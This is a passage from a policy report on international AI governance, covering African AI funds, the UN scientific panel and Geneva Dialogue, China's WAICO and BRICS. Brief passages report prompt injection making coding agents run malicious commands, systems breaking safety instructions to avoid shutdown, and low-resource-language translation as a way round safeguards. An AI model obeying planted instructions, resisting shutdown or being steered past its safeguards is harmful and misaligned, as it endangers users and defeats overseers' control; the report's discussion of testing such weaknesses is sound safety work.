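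In February 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched an initiative to raise up to $10 billion by 2035, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank, UNDP and Partners Launch the Ai 10 Billion Initiative*. In November the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed another $10 billion fund but announced no backers.

| Scheme | Size | Progress |
|---|---|---|
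| Africa AI Fund (Kigali declaration) | $60 billion | Largely on paper in January 2026 |
| AI Fund for Africa (Africa AI Council) | $1–2.5 billion | Proposed |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative (development bank and UN) | Up to $10 billion by 2035 | Seeking partners |
| Adesina's fund | $10 billion | Proposed, with no backers |
| United Arab Emirates' initiative | $1 billion | Over 10% in use, according to an official |

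The Emirati scheme is the only one with reported large-scale spending, and it works quite differently from the fund in the declaration. Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026) quotes an official from the Abu Dhabi Exports Office, which finances Emirati exporters and can lend to governments that buy from them. An African ministry may get a useful data centre this way, but an Emirati company gets the contract, which is hard to reconcile with "Africa-first" procurement.

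African institutions are also spending some money. iAfrica's *East African Nations Adopt AI Declaration, Launch Regional Fund* reports that two of them gave $10,000 each to 16 start-ups in East Africa, and that the region's governments have agreed to set up a regional AI fund. Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026) reports that Smart Africa and a partner launched a group in December 2026 to help the Africa AI Council's working groups, one of which deals with investment. The larger sums may still come. The $60 billion fund has hardly any money in it so far, so safety work can't be taking much from it, though it could still take up officials' time.

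### Why little attention may be rational

A government may have practical reasons for ignoring frontier risk. It may have very few officials who understand AI, and it needs them to write a data protection law or check a contract for hospital software. It has urgent problems in health, education and energy, and no frontier laboratory for a safety regulator to inspect. Iluobe and Selvan quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who goes further and says Africa "should not even talk about AI when access to common electricity is not available".

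In the invented example in the discussion of Bletchley, a safety programme averted $11 of expected loss worldwide for every dollar spent. Africa produces about 2.5% of world output, so if losses were proportional to output, the continent would gain about 28 cents of the $11. A country with a twentieth of Africa's output would gain just over one cent. Its finance minister would not find the spending worthwhile unless the programme were about 70 times as effective, or unless she valued lives at much more than the output they produce.

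However, this only shows that a poor country shouldn't pay for the whole world's safety. Protecting its own hospitals from a cyberattack is different, because most of the benefit stays at home. Persuading richer countries to pay is also different, because it might take only a few diplomats.

Iluobe and Selvan object that the most important AI risks for Africa are not distant. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions, and the country votes again in 2027. This is a good reason to work on disinformation, which many of the strategies already cover, but it is not a reason to work on frontier risk as well.

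They also think that technology companies encourage governments to see safety as an obstacle to growth. That may be true, but ministers whose voters have no electricity have reason to care about growth even without lobbying.

Their point about lock-in is stronger. If a government builds its tax system around one company's model, changing supplier later will be expensive, even if it learns the model is unsafe. Asking about safety before signing the contract takes little time. Officials therefore have a reason to deal with part of frontier risk now, even if they accept that it is a low priority.

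### Do fragile states have more to fear?

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024) that severe harms would hit poorer countries hardest. They use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that can do economically valuable tasks at least as well as people, and they expected such systems within five to ten years.

Their argument relies on weaknesses that many of these countries already have. Foreign powers could supply AI weapons where armed groups are fighting, as they have reportedly supplied drones to both sides in Sudan. A ruler could use AI to watch opponents cheaply where courts are corrupt and privacy law is weak. The ruler might also prefer AI weapons to soldiers, because soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Countries that compete through cheap labour could lose export income if AI replaces their workers.

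The same attack would plausibly do more damage to a country with weaker defences. But if an AI system killed everyone, countries with strong institutions would not be spared. Fragility matters most for harms that a well-run country could survive, such as an attack on the power grid or an epidemic.

Even for those harms, a state's fragility is at least as good a reason to spend on institutions as to spend on frontier risk. A country with weak courts could strengthen them, and one with a poor health service could train more nurses. Most people would call these measures development, and they resemble the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

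Surveillance raises another problem, since the government itself may be the threat. A president who wants to monitor his opponents is unlikely to appoint experts to stop him. Abungu and colleagues also ask researchers and civil society to get involved, but they note that many civil society groups are short of money or have come under government control.

Abungu and colleagues acknowledge that poorer countries can do little alone. People can use a virtual private network to get around a national ban on a model, and the computers that run it may be abroad. As far as they knew in 2024, no regulator in the Global South had investigated the use of AI in its country. They conclude that governments should try to influence AI while companies are still developing it. This is practical only if these governments already have some influence, and their countries' greater vulnerability doesn't provide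 it.

### Does safety make adoption last?

In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) appeal to ministers who put development first. They argue that people and investors will keep using AI only if they trust it, and that safety measures create that trust. If they are right, a ministry doesn't have to choose between safety and growth.

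One of their main figures is wrong. They write that cybercrime cost African nations 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, in 2021. Using BusinessDay's figure for the continent's GDP, $4.12 billion is about 0.15%, and 10% would be about $278 billion. For both numbers to be right, Africa's GDP would have to be only $41 billion, less than half of Kenya's. The dollar figure is more believable, and it suggests that cybercrime is a serious cost but not a crippling one.

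Their example from Costa Rica is more persuasive. In 2022, criminals attacked more than 20 government agencies with ransomware, which locks up files until the victim pays. The government declared a national emergency, and Wiaterek and colleagues put the cost at about 2.4% of annual GDP. Because the attack came before ChatGPT, it doesn't show how much AI adds to the danger. But it does show how much a cyberattack can cost a small country, which is a good argument for cybersecurity, especially if AI makes such attacks more common.

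They also credit security and institutional backing for the success of M-PESA, Kenya's mobile money service. People need to trust a service that holds their savings, but Kenya's central bank let M-PESA start in 2007, years before the country had a law on mobile money. The example supports the case for secure products and an attentive regulator, but not necessarily for a full set of rules in advance.

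Wiaterek and colleagues say that public trust in AI is already high in the Global Majority, so a lack of trust can't be what is holding back adoption there. Abungu and colleagues treat this trust as a danger, because trusting people are easier to manipulate. The best version of the trust argument is probably that a scandal could destroy that trust. If an automated system wrongly cut off thousands of pensions, people might avoid the next system even if it worked well.

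This argument works for harms that users notice. Customers leave a bank if thieves empty their accounts, but few people in Lagos would stop using a chatbot because it might help someone abroad design a pathogen. Safety measures can therefore help development while doing little about catastrophic risk, and a minister who fully agrees with Wiaterek and colleagues could still leave the governance of frontier models to the countries that build them.

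### What a government can do without a frontier developer

The most useful measures cost little or would be worth having even without an AI catastrophe. Procurement is a good place to start because governments are already buying AI. The "Africa-first" policy specifies which sellers officials should favour but not what to ask them. A contract could require the supplier to share its safety tests and report serious incidents within a few days. If an electricity company bought an AI agent to balance its grid, the contract could also require that staff be able to disconnect the agent and run the grid by hand.

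A small country may have to accept whatever terms a large supplier offers. Several countries using the same contract would have more bargaining power, and the Kigali signatories already plan to use the African Continental Free Trade Area to build a market for AI. Some suppliers would charge more to accept the contract's terms, so countries could sensibly keep the strictest ones for systems that could do serious damage.

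Governments can also prepare for incidents. A response team needs to know how to isolate a ministry's network, restore its records from offline copies and reach the right person at an AI company at any hour. A laboratory that detects disease outbreaks early would be a similar precaution against biological attacks.

African institutions may be better than the developers at testing models in local languages. A 2025 study that iAfrica cites found that major language models supported only 42 of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages, and only Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy consistently. Iluobe and Selvan cite research by Ireri and colleagues, who found that safety tests from elsewhere don't transfer reliably to African settings.

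Researchers could run a simple test of a model's safeguards by translating 200 dangerous requests into Hausa and counting how many it refuses. If it refuses 190 in English but only 140 in Hausa, anyone with a translation tool has a way around the safeguards, so the result matters to people in London as well as Kano. Data workers in Nairobi already have much of the experience needed for this testing, though they should get better pay and counselling than they have had.

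Joint negotiation is the remaining option. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, by Abungu, Adan and Michelle Malonza, identifies several ways countries without a frontier developer might have influence. They may host the data centres used to train a model, supply the people who give it feedback, or have developers who adapt open-weight models. They can also help write international rules.

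The first two give Africa little power at present. The continent has about 0.6% of the world's data-centre capacity, and Meta's decision to end its contract with Sama showed how easily a client can take its work elsewhere. International rules look more promising. *Can apparent bystanders* points to negotiations on climate change and on patents. In the patent negotiations, developing countries argued that public health mattered more than intellectual property, and in 2001 they won a declaration from the World Trade Organization that its patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health.

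The 52 countries that signed in Kigali make up more than a quarter of the UN's members. Together they could ask for early warning of serious incidents, access to test results and money for tests in African languages. The scientific panel they endorsed could advise them, which would be cheaper than having each country set up the expert study group that Abungu and colleagues recommend.

The same bloc could also weaken safety rules. *Can apparent bystanders* considers a scenario in which Global South countries come to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development and so oppose any limit on frontier models, as some governments have opposed limits on fossil fuels. The Kigali signatories have not gone that far, but their declaration gives their diplomats many more reasons to ask for access to AI than for limits on it.

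## The United Nations panel and Global Dialogue in Geneva

African governments can raise both access to AI and its dangers at the United Nations, where every member state has one vote in the General Assembly. In August 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Delegates discussed both development and safety at the first Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026. Afterwards, the co-chairs found agreement mostly on development and human rights.

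### What the General Assembly created

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the rules for both bodies. Governments adopted it without a vote, fulfilling a promise they had made in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation.

| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, in a personal capacity, for three years | Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" |
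| Work | Reviews existing research | Meets once a year for up to two days |
| Result | An annual report, plus briefs on particular topics | A summary by two co-chairs |
| Limits | No policy prescriptions, nothing on military AI | No power to make rules, nothing on military AI |

The panel can't inspect a model or order OpenAI to hand over its test results, so it depends on research that others have published.

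The General Assembly gave the Dialogue a development purpose. Governments are to discuss AI to help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals and close digital divides. Safe AI is the first of seven subjects listed under that purpose, and the others include capacity gaps, human rights and open models. A delegate worried about loss of control could raise it under safety or human oversight. Work isn't on the list, so a union would have to raise dismissals under AI's "social, economic" implications.

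### Forty members and two votes against

The panel's members came from more than 2,600 candidates. After an open call, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, recommended 40 people to the General Assembly. No more than two could share a nationality or an affiliation, UN staff were ineligible, and candidates had to disclose any conflicts of interest.

Fifteen of the panel's 40 members come from the UN's Western regional group, ten from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. The Western group has 15% of the UN's member states but 37.5% of the panel's members. Even so, African experts have a much larger role on the panel than African governments had on the second day at Bletchley Park, which none of them attended.

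The General Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Another 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

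The United States called the panel a "significant overreach", according to WTOP's *UN approves 40 member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The objection concerns the UN's right to deal with AI, not the quality of the panel's science. That is a strong charge against a panel that is not allowed to recommend policy, although governments could later use its findings to justify rules that Washington dislikes.

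Uruguay's delegation welcomed the list on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. The group had wanted a merit-based selection process that ensured regional and academic diversity (Group of 77, 2026).

### What the panel found

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, about three months after the panel first met. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The members broadly agree with the report's findings but don't all endorse every point.

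The panel describes rapid progress in AI capabilities. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that researchers wrote to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The panel adds that models are still unreliable, often get facts wrong and perform much worse in most languages than in English.

The panel thinks safeguards are falling behind. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. In one set of tests, attackers hid instructions in documents that AI coding agents read, and the agents ran malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, such as laws, standards and voluntary commitments, but found that few measure their real-world effects.

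On loss of control, the panel warns that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that some systems in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It concludes that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It doesn't estimate how likely such outcomes are, so a finance minister can't use the report to work out how much to spend on preventing them.

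The panel's findings on unequal access are more detailed. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, and companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. The panel argues that access alone isn't enough, because a country that relies on foreign models may have little control over their safeguards or how well they work locally.

One of the panel's examples is Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. A machine translation system has turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into "You have been given intravenous insecticides", so a clinic would be better off without that system, even if access were free.

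The panel is more cautious about AI's effects on work. It compares the payroll study's employment gap for young Americans in AI-exposed jobs with Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It takes the difference as evidence that AI's effects vary with institutions. That may be true, but the American gap is for one age group, so the results don't allow a clean comparison of the two countries.

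The panel also warns that policies based on research into rich countries, large firms and formal jobs may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. It lists data annotation as part of a global supply chain that needs more study, but says almost nothing about the conditions of the people who do it.

### How much room each subject gets

The two chapters of evidence take up 31 pages. The table's page counts run from the start of each section to the start of the next, so they are approximate.

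| Subject | Pages |
|---|---|
| Human rights, information, culture and children | 9 |
| Concentration, unequal access and what countries need to benefit | 6 |
| Capabilities and how to measure them | 6 |
| Security, alignment and the environment | 3 |
| Governance and reliability | 3 |
| Science, health, education and farming | 2 |
| The economy, including work | 1 |
| AI agents, including loss of control | 1 |

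Loss of control also comes up in the executive summary and the security section, and jobs come up in several places, but neither gets nearly as much space as unequal access. Page counts don't measure importance, and the panel hasn't ranked the subjects. A ranking would come close to policy advice, which the panel isn't allowed to give.

The panel identifies work that serves both agendas, such as testing models' safeguards in languages with little training data. National safety institutes in poorer countries could run some of these tests.

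Open-weight models give poorer countries more independence but make misuse harder to control. The panel describes this trade-off but does not say how capable a model would have to be before its developer should keep the weights private.

Some critics question the panel's independence. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an article whose title includes the claim that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". The panel's members have promised not to take instructions from governments, and the UN staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. But UN staff also run the panel's secretariat, and the panel calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between governments and AI developers, so readers may want support for that recommendation from outside the UN as well.

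### Two days at the Palexpo centre

The Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July, just before the UN's AI for Good summit. It had four themes:

- the opportunities and wider implications of AI;
- bridging AI divides;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
- human rights and human oversight.

Guterres named four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. His proposals included a child safety pledge by AI companies, guaranteed access for developing countries and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. He also asked for controls on autonomous weapons, which the Dialogue has no mandate to discuss.

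Governments made different requests. The American speaker, Katie Strickland of the White House science office, emphasised adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Roberto Viola, speaking for the European Union, wanted a credible, independent scientific baseline so that countries could avoid a race to the bottom. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for "financing & measurable progress" in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, who co-chaired the meeting with Egriselda López of El Salvador, wanted AI to become a global public good with safety built into its design.

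These positions partly overlap. A government could accept both the European baseline and the South Centre's financing, and even the Americans wanted wider adoption. But the financing needs a donor, and no country has to become a donor to pursue growth through adoption.

### Governments put capacity first

Before the meeting, organisations and individuals sent the UN more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

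This is some of the best evidence on how priorities differ at the UN, though it has limits. People who write to the UN are not a random sample of the public. "Safety" can mean protecting children from chatbots as well as preventing a catastrophe, so the result doesn't show that most groups favour a focus on catastrophic risk from frontier models. And a poor country's government may rank capacity first because it needs trained staff before it can do anything about safety.

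More than 500 submissions, only about a third of the total, asked for the process to continue after July. The UN nevertheless called this an area of consensus, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw agreement emerging:

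- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, not just access;
- deep divides in computing power, data and skills make sustained investment essential;
- AI governance must protect human rights throughout a system's life, and especially protect children;
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to work together.

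None of the four deals with testing frontier models or keeping control of them, even though safe AI was one of the meeting's themes and the panel had warned of catastrophe a week earlier. None covers jobs either. The Dialogue's programme covered both agendas, but the resulting agreement favours development.

Child protection may have done well because it is hard to oppose and fits both agendas. The G7 also adopted a declaration on online safety for minors in June. If governments can agree on testing chatbots before children use them, some of the same evaluators and methods could later help test for more dangerous capabilities.

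### How many countries came?

The published attendance figures differ:

| Source | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| The co-chairs | 163 delegations | Over 3,000 |
| The EU's diplomatic service | Over 170 | Over 4,200 |
| Tanner and colleagues | All 193 UN member states | No figure |

The co-chairs' figures, in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, are the best measure of government participation because they count delegations. The higher European figures, from EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), may include people who registered or joined online, or countries represented only by companies and campaigners. The figure of 193 is the number of governments entitled to take part, so if 163 sent a delegation, at least 30 did not.

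That is still a much wider turnout than the 28 countries at Bletchley Park. The UN advisory body had found that 118 countries had joined none of seven major initiatives. Attendance at the Dialogue is a better answer to that finding than signatures on a summit declaration, because governments sent people. The panel nevertheless repeats 118 as the number of countries not engaged in major AI governance discussions, without allowing for the Dialogue or the New Delhi summit.

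### What a seat was worth

Developing countries formally took part "with full standing to shape outcomes", as the UN had said they would, but a government still has to pay for flights and hotels in Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities. The General Assembly only encouraged donors to help with travel.

The size of a delegation also mattered. According to the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the sessions on AI's opportunities and on AI divides ran at the same time, so a country with one delegate had to miss one of them. The first plenary for governments lasted two hours, so each of the 163 delegations would have had about 44 seconds if all of them had spoken.

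The co-chairs had much more influence than an ordinary delegation because they chose the main topics and drafted the summary. One co-chair must come from a developing country, so rich countries don't hold this power alone. But the summary is the co-chairs' own account of the meeting. Governments didn't negotiate its wording, and a government that disagrees with it hasn't broken any promise.

Campaigners were even less certain of their influence. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports on a meeting of civil society, academics and companies held straight after the Dialogue. It says participants concluded that the UN had created places to exchange views but had not shown how their contributions affected outcomes, and that they called for a move from "symbolic inclusion to actual agency".

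Publishing each main request beside the co-chairs' response to it would be a fairly easy improvement. Campaigners could then see which requests the co-chairs rejected and why.

### A fund without agreed funding

The Global Fund for AI would give developing countries more concrete help than representation alone. UN advisers suggested in 2024 that it receive $350 million to $1 billion a year, and in New Delhi Guterres asked for $3 billion. The scientific panel says such a fund "may help" countries pool the data, computing power and talent they need.

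In July 2026 the panel still described the $3 billion fund as a proposal. The areas of agreement from Geneva call for sustained investment but don't mention the fund, an amount or a contributor, and neither text records a pledge. Even if donors provided the full amount, it would be about $1.36 for each of the 2.2 billion people still offline. The fund could pay for shared datasets or regional computing centres, but not for everything the panel says countries need.

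The panel's own funding gives some reason for doubt. The General Assembly told the UN to support the panel and the Dialogue within its existing resources, and the panel relied on contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. A global fund would need far more money, and donors would probably want a say in how to spend it. If the largest donors chose the projects, poor countries could again take part without much influence.

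### Is universal agreement bound to be weak?

A forum for every country has to include governments that want strict limits on AI, governments that want access to it and governments that want the UN to leave it alone. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says that including everyone gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every government will accept.

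If each government independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposed rule, the chance that all 193 would accept it would be only 14%, compared with 85% for a group of 16. Real governments influence one another, so these numbers are only an illustration, but even rare objections can prevent agreement in a large group that requires unanimity.

The General Assembly can avoid this problem by voting, as it did when it appointed the panel. But its resolutions on AI don't bind governments, and a majority can't make the United States regulate OpenAI. The United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, matter far more to a rule on developers than 100 countries without such companies. Tanner and colleagues report that experts at a discussion in July doubted the General Assembly would achieve much without cooperation between the two.

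Supporters of a universal forum reply that people won't follow rules they had no part in making. This argument is most convincing for rules about how AI is used. If governments want hospitals and electricity companies everywhere to report AI incidents, they need the cooperation of the countries where those organisations operate. A country that thinks the rules are a way to keep it dependent may refuse to share information, or may choose a supplier that ignores them.

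The reply works less well for rules about how models are developed. Enforcing a rule that Google must test a model before release depends on the country that regulates Google, not on Senegal, though Senegal's consent still matters for the rule's legitimacy.

The smaller summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul didn't produce binding rules either, so universal membership can't be the only reason agreements are weak. A plausible compromise is for a small group to agree on technical tests and for the UN to discuss acceptable risk, incident reporting and help for countries that can't run the tests themselves.

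### New York in May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs are the UN ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean country with about 50,000 people. They have a harder job than their predecessors because the General Assembly wants governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance.

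The panel should help governments. It has begun to publish thematic briefs, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. But even if scientists agree that loss of control is possible, governments will still have to decide whether to discuss it before computing centres or teacher training.

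The common understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. Tanner and colleagues place it in May, but the Center on International Cooperation gives September 2027, which fits the resolution's reference to the General Assembly's eighty-second session. At the review, governments may decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue. By then some of them will also have a place in the separate AI organisation that China is setting up, which will give their few AI specialists more meetings to attend.

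## China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the BRICS countries

China is setting up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, nine days after the UN's Global Dialogue ended. President Xi Jinping called it a major move to answer the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

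China and the United States both want to sell AI to developing countries and win their diplomatic support. A promise of development can therefore help the country that makes it as well as the countries that accept it.

### What the members agreed to

Magliveras (2026), who teaches international law at the University of the Aegean, describes the agreement article by article. The members want to make human-centred AI available to all, create an open and non-discriminatory environment for developing it, close the AI divide and jointly manage AI's risks. WAICO may work only on civilian AI.

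WAICO is supposed to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, build skills, encourage open-source development and align national strategies, rules and technical standards. If Zambia's health ministry wanted software to read chest X-rays, WAICO could introduce it to a Chinese or Brazilian developer. But none of the functions Magliveras lists would let WAICO inspect a model or give orders to a company.

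A Council of all the members makes the decisions, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. At least two thirds of the members must attend. With 38 members, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 could carry a decision if nobody abstained, which is less than half the membership. (Magliveras says 13 votes would be enough with 29 members, but two thirds of the necessary 20 is 14.)

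Magliveras mentions no Chinese veto, so the other members could in principle outvote China. They might hesitate if they hoped to receive Chinese technology.

Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from its projects. A cloud company could therefore donate to WAICO while looking for customers through its matching service. The Council must approve each donation, and donors may not distort WAICO's purposes, but the members will have to decide what counts as distortion.

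The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. China was the first country to ratify it, in November 2026, and its foreign ministry was still talking about setting WAICO up, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as both the date the agreement takes effect and the date of the Russian decree accepting it, and may have confused the two.

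### Who joined

Eight more countries signed at the end of July, and China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members in November. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project on standards in China, lists the first 37. The table compares those 37 with the countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, by UN statistical region.

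| Region | WAICO | Share of members | New Delhi | Share of endorsing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 13 | 35% | 12 | 13% |
| Asia | 16 | 43% | 25 | 28% |
| Europe | 3 | 8% | 35 | 39% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | 14% | 13 | 14% |
| Oceania, United States and Canada | 0 | 0% | 5 | 6% |
| Total | 37 | 100% | 90 | 100% |

African countries make up a much larger share of WAICO than of the New Delhi endorsers, although more than three quarters of African countries have not joined WAICO. At least three WAICO members (Myanmar, Oman and Tanzania) also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, while at least two (Pakistan and South Africa) did not. India is not on SESEC's list. Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya had all signed the Bletchley Declaration, so joining an organisation focused on development doesn't mean a government has rejected the frontier-risk agenda.

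Joining WAICO in one way shows more commitment than being on the longer New Delhi list, because WAICO members will have to pay. But most governments that could have joined have not. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) says that representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the July conference where 29 countries signed.

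The members also have different reasons for joining. Kazakhstan's government wanted to exchange good practice, build capacity and narrow the technology gap, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* quotes Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, as saying that membership would help promote Russian technology in foreign markets.

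Workers have no obvious way to take part. SESEC says the Council can give observer status to other countries and intergovernmental organisations, but doesn't mention unions or campaign groups. A data labeller in Nairobi would have to rely on Kenya's government to represent her, though it is trying to limit whom she can sue.

### BRICS and independent evaluation

BRICS is a group of emerging economies that was named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa and now includes other countries. Seven of its members are on SESEC's list: Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa. According to Magliveras, some observers see WAICO as an offshoot of BRICS and of the statement on AI governance that BRICS leaders adopted in July 2025. In that statement, the leaders called for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance and for developing countries to have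 better access to the technology.

The leaders returned to AI in September 2026 at a summit in New Delhi. Their New Delhi Declaration is separate from the one of the same name that governments endorsed at the AI summit in February. They promised to carry out the 2025 statement and called for wider access to AI resources, stronger safeguards and broader participation, according to ITWeb, a South African technology publication. The risks they highlighted were security threats, data protection failures, cybercrime, misinformation, disinformation, hate speech and deepfakes.

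A severe cyberattack would fit under several of those headings, but loss of control would not. Still, the BRICS leaders named more dangers than governments did in the February declaration.

At the September summit, President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa proposed that BRICS create an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI. This could serve both agendas, because evaluators could test a medical chatbot's usefulness and safeguards in isiZulu.

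The mechanism would be more useful if "evaluation" means testing models rather than reviewing published research, which the UN's scientific panel already does. The evaluators could start with Chinese open-weight models, which they can download without asking the developer.

Chinese models would also be a good test of the mechanism's independence. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Veronika Blablová says studies have found that the safeguards on some leading Chinese models are easier to get around than those on comparable Western ones. A BRICS body that depended on Chinese money might be reluctant to publish a result like that.

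China has started a similar effort. Tanner and colleagues report that in July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models.

### What China means by control

Chinese officials do talk about severe risks. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says that China wants AI to remain under human control and opposes letting models train themselves into a superintelligence that nobody can control. Many people who put catastrophic risk first would agree.

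Chatham House adds that human control in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. Stopping a chatbot from criticising the party is a different kind of control from shutting down an agent that has copied itself to other computers, and a government could be very good at the first without having made any progress on the second.

China and the United States both worry about losing control of AI, so they at least have something to discuss, and in September they agreed to talk about AI incidents. WAICO's aims also allow work on severe risks, but its members have not yet said whether they will do any.

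### The American alternative

The United States mainly offers developing countries the chance to buy American technology. In July 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete AI packages, which can include chips, cloud services, models and applications. Companies propose the packages, and the government can help with diplomacy and finance. A country that bought one could get a working system sooner than if it assembled the parts itself, but it might find the supplier hard to replace.

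Pax Silica, the American-led group that India joined in February, instead aims to secure supplies of chips, AI infrastructure and minerals. The State Department launched it in December 2025. According to Tanner and colleagues, ten partners joined in June, including Argentina, Kazakhstan, Panama and the European Union, bringing the number of signatories to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

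Pax Silica's funding is for moving chips and minerals, not for giving poor countries computing power. The State Department expects to make three awards of $1 million to $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. The awards are meant to pay for a platform that speeds up and tracks these shipments, starting with Panama's ports and customs. Faster trade may benefit Panama but would do little for a university in Senegal.

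American policy has also been hard to predict. Blablová points out that the United States briefly required export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models. She thinks such changes could make China look like the more stable partner. A hospital whose records system relied on one of those models would have reason to agree, even if it thought the American model was safer.

### Do safety rules keep poorer countries out?

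Chinese writers have a broader complaint. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis by China's Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, which sees two possible paths for AI governance: an open-source, inclusive one led by China through WAICO, and one in which the United States relies on export controls and small, exclusive groups. China's government has described the controls as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

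The argument about export controls can also apply to Western rules about risk. Suppose a safety audit costs $1 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on the audit, while a start-up in Dakar with $2 million in revenue would spend half. If a rule requires the audit before either can sell its products, it protects the large company from competition, even if the rule's only purpose is safety.

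This is a good argument against applying the same requirements to everyone, but a weaker one against rules that cover only the most capable models, because the start-up in Dakar isn't training one. The American government doesn't require a licence for frontier models either. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, as Tanner and colleagues explain.

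This criticism applies better to European rules, because they can cover a foreign company that sells hiring software in Europe, even if its model is small. The European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months, which gives such companies longer to prepare but doesn't remove the cost of complying.

Frontier rules could still hurt the start-up indirectly, by stopping a large developer from publishing the weights of a free model the start-up had planned to adapt. Exempting small companies wouldn't resolve this conflict between access and reducing catastrophic risk.

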